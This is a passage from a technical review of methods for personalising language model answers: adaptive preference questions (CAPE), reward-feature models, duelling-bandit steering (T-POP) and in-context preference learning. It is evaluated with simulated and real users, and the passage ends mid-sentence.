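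Despite asking questions, reinforcement learning did worse than the population average, which required none, in three of the four subjects. This was largely because the reinforcement learning system passed on only the preferences that the user had stated, and the model writing the response was instructed to use neutral defaults for the rest. CAPE and the population average filled in every criterion from pooled data. Of CAPE's 12.3-point lead over reinforcement learning, 7 points could be gained without asking any questions. The comparison would have been fairer if the reinforcement learning system had used the population average for every criterion it hadn't asked about.

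Bose and colleagues also report that CAPE needs far fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. In social situations and common sense, reinforcement learning couldn't match CAPE's one-question score even with 15 questions. But in those two subjects the population average, which uses no questions, beat reinforcement learning with five, so this comparison too reflects the value of pooled data more than that of good questioning.

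The learned questions were themselves poor, however. Eight users with different profiles, including the Polish instrument maker, got the same first three questions about one psychiatric case. These covered hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. In mathematics, the system asked every user the same questions.

CAPE adapted its questions to users' answers more than reinforcement learning did. In an example about why someone might walk to work, it first asked two users whether they liked a conversational tone. It then asked the first user, who did, about humour and the second, who didn't, about formal definitions. CAPE found all three of each user's preferences, while reinforcement learning found one of the first user's and none of the second's. Across the four subjects, when two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62%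 of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning.

### How much the choice of question matters

Choosing questions based on the user's earlier answers helped less than the example suggests. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations from CAPE, so that each answer affected only the criterion it was about, asking questions improved on the population average very slowly. With correlations, five randomly chosen questions closed 21% of the gap to the oracle, and five adaptive questions closed 24%. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones.

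Even that saving is hard to see in the raw grades. On the judge's scale, random choice trailed the best adaptive rule by 0.01 in every subject, which is no larger than the variation between trials. In mathematics, random choice (4.36) scored slightly higher than plain information gain (4.34). CollabLLM adapted often without scoring well, changing its follow-up questions 28% to 44% of the time but scoring below 27% of the oracle everywhere.

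The formula for uncertainty may be part of the explanation. In the regression version, the variance of a prediction is zᵀΣz + σ². The first term reflects the uncertainty, Σ, that remains in the weights after offline learning, and the second is constant noise. The noise term doesn't shrink as the user answers, unlike the variance in the earlier example of length and vocabulary, so the formula may rank questions badly.

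A larger study, *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026), tested adaptive questions on real people's answers to 91 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The researchers described each respondent as a mixture of 2,058 personas, based on profiles of real Americans, and had GPT-5-mini estimate how each persona would answer. The task was to predict a respondent's answers to five questions after seeing answers to some of the other 86. The table converts the results for 17,692 people into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the system gave to the true answer. Treating the four options as equally likely would score 25%.

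| Questions asked | Adaptive | Same well-chosen set for everyone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| 15 | 36.8% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 37.6% | 36.4% |

Adaptive questions did best when five or ten were asked, by about half a percentage point, but the fixed set was better from 15 onwards. Wang and colleagues explain that the personas don't match real people exactly, so early answers can point the system to the wrong personas, and later questions then build on that mistake. The results fit this explanation. If the model were accurate, extra answers should help on average, but asking all 86 questions gave 36.9%, less than asking the best 20.

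When Wang and colleagues instead generated artificial respondents from the personas, adaptive questions did better for any number of questions short of the full set. A simulation can therefore exaggerate the value of adapting, although CAPE's five questions are within the range where adapting also helped with real people. Wang and Zollo (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, likewise report better predictions in opinion polling when a language model picks the most informative next question.

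### The cost of learning what to ask

Bose and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning struggles. With 20 criteria and five questions, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible question sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the number of questions. Since each conversation produces a single score, they argue, a learner has to explore a substantial fraction of the sequences to find out which work for which users. With complete profiles, every answer is a training example, and the number of profiles needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria, regardless of how many questions the system will later ask.

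The count of question sequences is correct, but it is an obstacle only for a learner that treats every sequence as unrelated to the others. The information a system has after five answers depends on which questions it asked and very little on their order. Ignoring order leaves 15,504 sets of questions. If each question added a fixed amount to the final score, the learner would have to estimate only 20 numbers, one per question. Real questions overlap, so the difficulty lies between these two cases. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from the results of games against itself, although Go has far too many possible games to enumerate.

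Bose and colleagues' argument gives a plausible reason for the poor results, since one score per conversation is a weak signal, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning needs exponentially many conversations. The lower bounds they cite grow only polynomially with the number of states, and the exponential appears because they count every possible history of questions and answers as a separate state. Some problems do require exponential search, such as opening a combination lock, which gives no reward until every digit is right. But one good preference question improves the response even if the other four are wasted.

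They acknowledge that a cleaner experiment would keep CAPE's model of correlations fixed and use reinforcement learning only to choose questions, with a reward after each answer. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues ran this experiment, but Wang and colleagues describe a suitable reward, based on how much each answer reduces uncertainty. These rewards add up to the total reduction over the conversation, so the learner gets earlier feedback on the same goal.

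Learning from complete profiles also shifts work from later users to earlier ones. Profiles covering 15 criteria for 50 users on each of 80 problems contain 60,000 answers per subject. Here, language models supplied the answers. If real people took ten seconds over each one, they would need about 167 hours, at a cost of about $2,600 at the interface designers' hourly wage. A company could easily afford that, but every earlier user would have to answer 15 questions about a problem so that later users could answer five.

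The population average takes less data to learn than the correlations, because one answer from each person is enough. A correlation requires two answers from the same person, so the data must record who gave each answer, and 15 criteria have 105 pairwise correlations to learn. The population average produced 75.5 of CAPE's 80.8 points.

### Invented users and real ones

The correlations that CAPE learned came from language models. A model wrote each profile from the person's job, hobbies and personality, along with any preferences it had already given that person, and was instructed to keep the new preferences consistent with the old. The correlations may therefore be stereotypes of how people such as a shy night-shift inspector or a Vietnamese grandmother like to learn.

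Language models exaggerate such links. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found that models overstate the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar results for other surveys.

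Bose and colleagues tested every method on the same simulated users, but exaggerated correlations among those users' preferences would still favour the method that relies on them. If a correlation of 0.6 among simulated users were 0.3 among real people, an answer would remove 9% of the variance instead of 36%.

Li and colleagues based the personalities on an established bank of questionnaire items and drew at random on three language models, so that no single model's biases would dominate. They concede that simulated users may not fully capture how people express preferences. Bose and colleagues say that the correlations are robust and consistent across subjects, and that human evaluation confirms PrefDisco's reliability. But consistency across subjects is weak evidence, because the same language models wrote the profiles for all of them.

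The human evaluation was also narrow. Three graduate students judged whether 20 criteria were relevant to each of 20 problems, and agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.463, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They didn't check whether the preferences were realistic or whether they go together in real people. Li and colleagues also report that annotators matched the majority vote 61.5% of the time. But when three people answer yes or no, at least two must match the majority, so the average can't be lower than 66.7%. The figure may instead be how often the language model's choices matched the majority, in which case guessing would give 50%.

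Simulated users are also easier to question than people. In one variant of the reinforcement learning system, the questioner kept opening with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never expressed. A real person might well have objected, but the simulated user did not, so the training never discouraged the habit.

Real people are also less consistent than the simulated users, who were instructed to answer in line with their profiles. The retest of chatbot answers described earlier is consistent with a 20% chance that any given answer is the opposite of the person's usual one. With that much noise in the example of patients and students, a yes to reassurance would raise the prediction for plain words to 65% instead of 71%. The question would then raise correct guesses from 55% to 61% instead of 68%, which is less than half the improvement.

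## Shared reward features and the number of people in the pool

CAPE relies on criteria that language models wrote in advance. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead learn the criteria from comparisons, and work out how many people should supply those comparisons. They start with a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A chatbot that can't tell its users apart can always give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

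### The most that knowing the user can add

Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers answer A to answer B, and let E stand for the average over users. A system that has to choose before it knows who is asking can satisfy at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of its users. If it knows the user first, it can satisfy E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller:

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

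For this pair of answers, knowing the user can add at most the difference between the two sides. With the 51/49 split, that difference is 49 points if everyone's taste is fixed and zero if everyone merely wavers between the answers. If people pick their usual answer 80% of the time, knowing the user raises the satisfied share from 50.6% to 80%. The estimated 10.5 points of error due to personal taste in the interface study were a gap of this kind.

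Users who prefer the same option add nothing to the gap, even if some prefer it much more strongly than others. If one person picks A 60% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time, both should get A.

The inequality assumes that the system knows z exactly. In practice the system has to estimate z, using features and weights learned from other people when the user is new.

### More people or more comparisons from each

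Barreto and colleagues therefore ask how far a model's results on its training data can differ from its results on users in general. Suppose m raters each make n comparisons. Call the model's average penalty on these comparisons L_S and its average penalty over all users L_D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

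V_within is the variance of the penalty among one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance across people of each person's average penalty, which is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly. Only V_within is divided by n, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces the error from V_within but not the error from V_between.

The table applies the formula to 12,000 comparisons, the number in the interface study. δ is 0.05, and the variances, 0.05 within people and 0.01 between people, are invented.

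| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 0.148 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.038 |
| 600 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 20 raters, the bound would still be 0.148 even if each made infinitely many comparisons. Twenty people may be unrepresentative, and asking them more questions can't correct that. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

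A second bound covers the usual case, where training picks the best model from a large set. It has the same form, with an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the set's size. A set of models that can treat users differently is larger than one that can't, so if everybody has the same taste, personalising requires more data and brings no benefit. The general estimate of the set's size depends on the number of possible requests and answers, which is enormous for text. The formula can therefore guide how to spend a budget, but it can't predict a language model's actual error.

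The first bound, with its one comparison per person, applies to a model that already has a prediction for every user. It doesn't count the data needed to get those predictions, and nobody can work out a person's tastes from a single choice. To cover new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of user weights as part of the model. For each user, the model first collects further comparisons from that person, then fits the weights and makes its prediction. These comparisons are in addition to the one counted in the bound.

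If fitting takes 30 comparisons per person, a total of 12,000 comparisons covers 387 people instead of 12,000. Once someone has made those 30, asking them for several more is better than immediately recruiting someone else. With the variances in the table, a standard formula from survey sampling, √(30 × 0.05/0.01), gives about 12 as the best number of extra comparisons, or 42 comparisons from each of roughly 285 people. The advice to favour more people over more comparisons per person still holds, but much less strongly.

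Existing datasets of real people are rarely like this. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests personalised reward models on two of them, excluding people with too little data. That leaves 1,287 users with about six conversations each in PRISM, and 40 users with about 3,750 comparisons each in a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

### Shared features and personal weights

The model that Barreto and colleagues propose, a reward-feature model, scores answer y to request x for user h as

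r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

Here φ is a list of features that a language model computes from the text, and w_h is a list of the user's weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, as in the interaction term of film recommenders.

Suppose there are two features, formality and brevity. Reply A scores 0.9 for formality and 0.3 for brevity, and reply B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in scores into the probability that a user prefers one reply to the other.

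| User | Weight on formality | Weight on brevity | A's lead over B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Eli | 1 | 2 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Farah | −2 | 1 | −1.6 | 17% |

Farah's negative weight means that she dislikes formality. *LoRe* (2025) presents a very similar model, developed at the same time, whose weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. That model can represent Farah's dislike only if training happens to produce a separate feature for informality.

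Nobody has to name the features, because the model learns them from raters' choices. Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of Gemma 1.1, a language model with two billion parameters, with one that outputs d numbers, usually 32. For each training comparison, the rater label determines which person's weights to use. Training adjusts those weights and the shared parameters to make the rater's actual choice more probable. The number of features has to be chosen carefully, because with too many the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater.

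Without rater labels, the model would produce a single score for everyone, and training would not push it to treat formality and brevity separately. Data without labels can still help later. *PerSPL* (2026) first learns from a user's labelled comparisons, then predicts what that user would think of responses from a shared pool with no user identities or preferences attached, and also trains on these predictions.

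When a new user arrives, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. It represents each comparison as the difference between the features of the two answers. It then finds the weights that best explain the user's choices with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or no from a weighted sum. The problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The fitting needs so little computation that it could run on the user's own device.

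### Results with synthetic users

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration and its use of synonyms for words in the request. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible sets of tastes. In the main experiments, each user had a 70% chance of liking each property, so most users liked it but many did not. Sixty of these simulated users labelled the training data, and the researchers tested the model on 500 new ones. The researchers did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the users' choices.

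The first row of the table shows an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices without rater labels. The other rows show the reward-feature model with 32 features.

| Comparisons from the new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (population average) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With ten comparisons, the personalised model beat the population average by 8 points, and with 30 it did so by 14. With five or fewer it did worse than the average, though Barreto and colleagues find it reassuring that even one comparison gives better results than chance. The adaptation step, as they describe it, includes nothing to pull the weights towards those of a typical rater when a user has given few answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*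 tries to deal with this scarcity by inferring a range of plausible weights for a new user instead of a single set.

The population average accounts for 61% of the improvement over chance at ten comparisons and 47% at 30, compared with more than 90% in the studies of interfaces and chatbots. The synthetic users were easier to learn about than people because they never contradicted themselves, so a perfect model could have predicted all of their choices. Each user's likes were also independent of one another, so liking long answers didn't make a user any more likely to like adverbs. The model could therefore use the pool to learn the average taste and which properties of an answer matter, but there were no correlations between preferences to learn.

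To find out whether rater labels matter, the researchers took the ordinary reward model, kept its internal features, and fitted new weights on them for each user. With ten comparisons, this predicted 62.9% of choices, practically the same as the 62.6% without adaptation. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how people differ. That is plausible, but the ordinary model also had 1,024 features, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, and 1,024 weights are much harder to fit to ten choices. Testing 32 features learned without rater labels would have isolated the effect of the labels.

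Showing the user's ten choices to a general-purpose chatbot didn't work either. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, were about as accurate as a coin toss. Their accuracy was higher, at 62% to 64%, for a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, but Gemini scored just as well without seeing any of that user's choices. Both models seem to have applied their own standard for a good answer.

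Accuracy rose as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100, as the bound predicts, but the researchers also lengthened training in proportion to keep the number of comparisons per rater the same. The experiment shows that accuracy improves with more raters and more data together. It does not show whether spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more people would help. The setup was also far from the ideal of one comparison per rater. With 60 raters, each supplied about 3,200 choices, which would take a person nine hours at ten seconds per choice.

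### Reward models in place of users

A second test used published reward models in place of users. These models had been trained on real people's preferences, and the researchers hadn't designed their criteria. Eight of them ranked answers from one dataset and ten ranked answers from another. Each was treated in turn as the new user, with the rest as the pool. After 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases, but for some of the simulated users it was no better than the population average.

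The researchers removed every example on which fewer than three models disagreed with the majority, which favoured personalisation. With eight models, this leaves only splits of 5 to 3 and 4 to 4, on which an average can't do well. But the pool had only seven or nine members, and the reward models differ less than individuals would because each reflects the average taste of many people. Both of these hindered personalisation. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real users. They may be right, but people are less consistent than reward models, which give the same answer every time.

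### Writing questions for the new user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arrived at the same formula independently and focused on fitting it with few questions. Their method, PReF, starts training from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, and looks for a short list of features and weights that reproduces the table. This requires several people to have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing data. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so the researchers had language models play its users and supply 50 judgements for each prompt. A few raters per pair may be enough. In the synthetic experiment by Barreto and colleagues, only about three raters judged each pair, although those raters never contradicted themselves.

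PReF chooses questions for a new user by tracking how uncertain its estimate is for each combination of weights. For the most uncertain combination, it generates two answers that differ as much as possible in that respect. If earlier choices have settled the user's taste for formality but not for humour, the next pair might be a funny reply and a serious one. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

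That is a much bigger saving than in CAPE, where five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones. This is probably because even a random question in CAPE is directly about one criterion, whereas two randomly chosen answers may hardly differ in any way that matters to the user.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set the weights, then 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is one of the few results with real people, and it is more impressive because the features came entirely from simulated users.

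It doesn't show how much the 15 answers contributed. Perhaps most people would have liked the same changes, such as a little more detail or a less formal tone. Giving each volunteer an answer made with the average weights of the other 27 would have tested this.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a check of this kind on PReF, LoRe and several related methods. On a recommendation benchmark, each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts for each user, and the researchers then replaced each user's fitted weights with somebody else's. The swap changed the chosen texts' scores by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a text's wording matches a reference. On that benchmark, what the methods had learned was not specific to individual users. Overlap in wording is a crude measure of taste, so the volunteers' results might still hold up under such a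 test, but developers could run it with little effort on any system with user weights.

Replacing the weighted sum with something more flexible has brought little improvement so far. Barreto and colleagues tried neural networks with several layers between the features and the score, and these predicted only 52% to 55% of choices after ten comparisons. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user an adapter with one shared part and one personal part. This method predicted 74.65% of choices between Reddit summaries, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

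### Pooling only similar people

A developer can also pool data only among users whose estimated preferences are similar. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users fall into hidden clusters whose members have the same weights, and that the features are already known. Its method estimates each user's weights, with a margin of error, from that user's own comparisons. It links two users if their estimates are closer than a chosen threshold, even after allowing for both margins, then refits each user's weights with the linked users' data included.

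The bound on the resulting error is proportional to

√d · (1 + γ√N) / √λ

where d is the number of features, γ is the threshold, N is the number of borrowed comparisons from people whose tastes are in fact different, and λ measures how much the combined data reveal about the least-covered preference. A looser threshold brings in more data, which raises λ and reduces the noise. It also raises N, which adds bias. Shrinkage makes a similar compromise between the user and the pool, but it gives everyone's data some weight, whereas here another person's data count fully or not at all.

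The method does not solve the cold-start problem. When a person has made only a few comparisons, the estimate of their preferences has such a wide margin of error that the system can't safely link them to anyone. A second version therefore asks the user extra questions about the least-covered preference. If the old data are badly unbalanced, one such comparison can be as useful as d old ones. But in the experiments the system asked 500 of these questions, far more than most users would answer.

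### Correcting for generous and harsh raters

People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with two numbers per person, using PRISM users' ratings of chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The method predicts rater j's rating as

rating = a_j × (shared reward) + b_j

Here b_j measures how generous the rater is, and a_j measures how widely the rater spreads the scores. The method estimates both from the rater's own ratings, then shrinks each estimate towards the average, as in the earlier example of a taste for humour.

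Across 1,394 people, predicting ratings with a single line for everyone gave a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinking those lines reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. Correcting only for how generously each person rates reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the improvement came from knowing who rates high and who rates low.

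This correction has no effect on comparisons, just as the film critic Joe's habit of marking everything low has none. As long as a_j is positive, every user gets the same ranking. Raj proves this and confirms it on the data, where accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without personal lines. The method is useful when a system combines ratings from different people or needs to predict the rating itself.

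It also uses data from real people to estimate how much data a personal adjustment needs. Personal lines with shrinkage beat the single line once a user had given five ratings, but did worse at around three. Without shrinkage, personal lines only matched the single line at 20 ratings. Even with shrinkage, predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that the second group could include many people from minorities, if they tend to supply fewer ratings and so get pulled harder towards the average. Demographics could not replace individual data, since only gender, out of six attributes, was reliably linked to generosity, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

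### How varied the pool has to be

A large pool of users may still be too uniform. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when a system that learns shared features and user weights together will stop recommending answers that are much worse for a user than the best possible one. The difference between the user's scores for the two answers is called regret. Kang requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which an error in the features could change somebody's best answer. Weights that vary in all dimensions meet this condition, but that takes at least as many users as features.

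Kang proves that if the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If it fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The equivalent result for learning from offline data is that expected regret falls exponentially as the dataset grows.

The proofs assume that the users form a fixed, finite set and that the system learns from the same people it serves. They also assume that users' true preferences follow the weighted-sum formula, with features the model can represent, and that for every user and request, one answer is best by at least some minimum margin. But real users often have no clear favourite, and three-quarters of the interface designers' choices were weak ones.

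Together, these assumptions seem to make the diversity condition hold automatically. If no user's choices can reveal an error in the features, that error leaves all of those users' scores unchanged, so it can't alter their best answers. An error that is almost impossible to detect changes the scores only slightly, too little to overturn a fixed margin. Kang's offline theorem is consistent with this, because it needs the same assumptions without listing diversity among them. The simulations can't settle the matter, because Kang didn't simulate a pool that lacked diversity. In the main simulation, which used ten varied users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or 40,000 comparisons per user, regret levelled off as predicted.

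Diversity clearly does matter for new users, whom the theorems don't cover. Suppose everyone in the pool gives formality and humour equal weight, though some care a little about both and others a lot. If the model rates an answer 0.3 too high for formality and 0.3 too low for humour, the two errors cancel for every rater, so no comparison from the pool can reveal them. For a new user who likes formality and dislikes humour, with weights of 1 and −1, the errors add up to a score that is 0.6 too high. The new user's own comparisons can't correct this, because adaptation changes only the weights, not the features. Adding a few raters who prefer one quality to the other would help, but adding another thousand with the same balance of tastes wouldn't.

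## Learning from one user during use

A system that learned the whole score function from the person it serves would not inherit errors in features learned from other people. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *T-POP*, and it needs no earlier data about the user. For each request, the user sees two answers and picks the better one, and the system uses that choice when it writes the next pair. The language model stays frozen, meaning its own parameters never change.

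### Steering a frozen model

A language model writes by giving every possible next token, or word fragment, a probability. T-POP adds a reward for the text so far with that token attached:

total = base model's probability + ω × reward

It then picks the token with the highest total. The number ω sets the strength of personalisation and is normally 1. Suppose the base model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of a reply and "Sure" 0.3. For a user who likes relaxed language, the reward might be 0.1 for "Certainly" and 0.5 for "Sure". The totals are 0.7 and 0.8, so the reply starts with "Sure". If ω is too large, the reward outweighs the probabilities and the text may stop making sense. In the tests, results were best with ω at 1 and worse at 2 and 5.

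A pretrained model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and a small neural network calculates the reward from the embedding. After every choice, the system refits the network to all of the user's choices so far. The refitting uses the same loss function as an ordinary reward model, plus a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

In effect, T-POP trains a separate reward model for each user. The network is small compared with a language model, but with an embedding of about a thousand numbers it has roughly a million weights. The reward-feature model fitted only 32 per user. T-POP's network learns from finished answers but has to score unfinished ones, and a choice between two whole answers doesn't show which words the user liked.

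### Choosing what to show

The system has to please the user and learn about them at the same time. Showing two near-identical versions of its best guess would please the user but reveal little about their preferences, while showing two very different answers would reveal more but both might be poor. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who can find out what a slot machine pays only by playing it. In a duelling bandit problem, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better.

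T-POP writes one answer as its best guess and the other with a bonus for tokens that would make that answer informative. The bonus is large when the two answers differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't tested. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward depends only on formality and humour, and that nine earlier pairs differed by one point in formality and not at all in humour. The bonus for a one-point difference is then 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32, for formality and 1/√(1 + 0), or 1, for humour. T-POP's default setting halves each bonus before adding it, so the humorous option gains 0.34 more than the other. Instead of these two features, T-POP actually uses the network's gradients, which measure how the score would change if each weight changed slightly.

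One answer in every pair is therefore partly an experiment, so *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) counts regret on both displayed answers. This is a sensible measure of the burden on users, who have to read both answers to choose between them.

### Twenty to sixty comparisons

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used four sets of questions and four preferences, for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. GPT-4o made every choice in place of real users, following instructions such as to prefer the answer that was as concise as possible.

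Scores rose sharply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. They then levelled off or fell slightly, which the researchers thought might be due to overfitting. T-POP's answers averaged 0.52 on an independent reward model, compared with 0.35 for the unmodified models and 0.45 for AMULET, the next-best method. T-POP's average lead over AMULET was 14.7%, but ranged from 28.0% on Qwen2 to less than 1% on Llama 3.1.

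As the judge, GPT-4o chose T-POP's answers over the unmodified model's 94.2% of the time. But GPT-4o had also made the choices T-POP learned from, using the same description of the preference. That description was a one-word instruction that never changed, and a real user's taste would be harder to learn.

Stating the preference in the prompt won 88.6% of the same kind of comparison, averaged across the models and preferences. For concise answers it did as well as T-POP, at 87.9%. But the independent reward model gave prompted answers a score of only 0.37, so the advantage of T-POP depends on the measure. Still, a user who wants short answers can say so in a sentence. Learning from comparisons should be more useful for tastes that people can't put into words, like those of the designers who could say only that one screen looked nicer, but the experiment didn't test such tastes.

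The comparisons also take time. Each answer could run to 128 tokens, or about 95 words. With answers of that length, a user reading 240 words a minute would spend about 16 minutes on the 40 answers in 20 comparisons, and 48 minutes on the 120 answers in 60 comparisons. About half of this is extra reading, since the user would have read one answer to each question anyway.

Generation also takes more computation. At each position, T-POP merges the base model's 40 most probable tokens for each of the two answers into one list, then scores every token on that list for each answer. The list contains between 40 and 80 tokens, so a full-length pair requires between 10,000 and 20,000 reward calculations. Once learning ends, T-POP writes a single answer, which requires about 5,000.

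### What T-POP takes from the pool

T-POP starts with no data about the user, but it relies on models trained on pooled data. Developers had already tuned the base models to follow instructions, and T-POP can choose only among tokens to which those models assign high probability. Pretraining also determines which differences between texts the embedding captures. A test with models of different sizes suggests how much the base model matters.

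| Base model | Score without T-POP | Score with T-POP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The larger Qwen model gained seven times as much as the smaller one with the same learning procedure. Unlike accuracy in the interface study, these scores can't show what share of the result comes from pooled data, because no point on the scale corresponds to guessing.

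CODuel, the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, also learns from duels but uses the pool more directly. It starts each new user with a mixture of preferences learned from earlier users' completed sessions, then updates that mixture after each choice the user makes. This should help most in the first few rounds, when T-POP has little or no information about the user.

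Another way to ask fewer questions is to assume that users never contradict themselves. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) generate a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for one request and ask the user to compare pairs. Each choice rules out every set of user weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The system pairs the option it currently rates highest with the one that could still beat it by the most. It stops when no option could beat the current best by more than a small margin.

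In the paper's illustration, a simulated user gets a picture of a videogame hero after nine comparisons, which is a lot to ask for one picture. A real user who picks their usual option 80% of the time would answer all nine consistently in only 13% of sessions. One inconsistent answer is enough to rule out the user's true weights, although the system may still find a picture they like.

### Putting the history in the context

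Another approach is to place the user's past choices or messages before each new request and have the model infer the user's preferences from them. This requires no fitting for each user and no extra questions if the history already exists, but the model has to process the history again with every request. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, tested an early version on simulated users. They trained a small model offline on the choices of three groups, then added each new user's choices to its context. Its predictions improved over 15 turns, even for users whose tastes mixed those of the groups. However, the task had only four possible answers and involved no text, so the experiment provides little evidence about language models.

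*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) is a harder test, with 2,830 questions from different people about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with criteria that matter to the person who asked it. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them, and models had to identify the answer that suited the user. Gemini-3-Flash did best, choosing correctly 72.4% to 75.9% of the time across the three subjects, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67.3% to 73.6%) and GPT-5.1 (65.5% to 70.9%).

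Because the researchers withheld the users' histories, these results show how well a model can guess without knowing the user, which is closer to predicting a population average than to adapting to one person. Some of the success probably came from differences in the answers' general quality. Human raters scored the unsuitable answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for helpfulness, so a model could often pick the right answer by picking the more helpful one.

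When Ma and colleagues added up to ten of the user's earlier posts to the reward models' input, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the models being trained only on requests and answers, and not on how to use a history. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a history. That separate model was trained on about 24,000 other users' questions, so this form of adaptation also depended on pooled data.

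When given the user's true criteria, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. The hard part is inferring those criteria from a record of the user's past behaviour.

### Test-time training

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models four past comparisons from each simulated user as a history, then swapped the labels so that the rejected answers appeared as the chosen ones. They used only swaps that should have reversed the correct prediction. The models changed just 14% of the predictions they had originally got right.

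The history did have some effect on the models. On one benchmark, adding it raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Accuracy on new requests was only 53%, which suggests that the model had memorised cues such as earlier questions instead of learning what the choices meant. An explicit instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

The researchers' solution, test-time training, writes the comparisons into a small part of the model's parameters, known as fast weights. For each past comparison, the model computes two lists of internal numbers, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. In a simplified, single-layer version, the update changes the score of a new answer with internal numbers k by an amount proportional to

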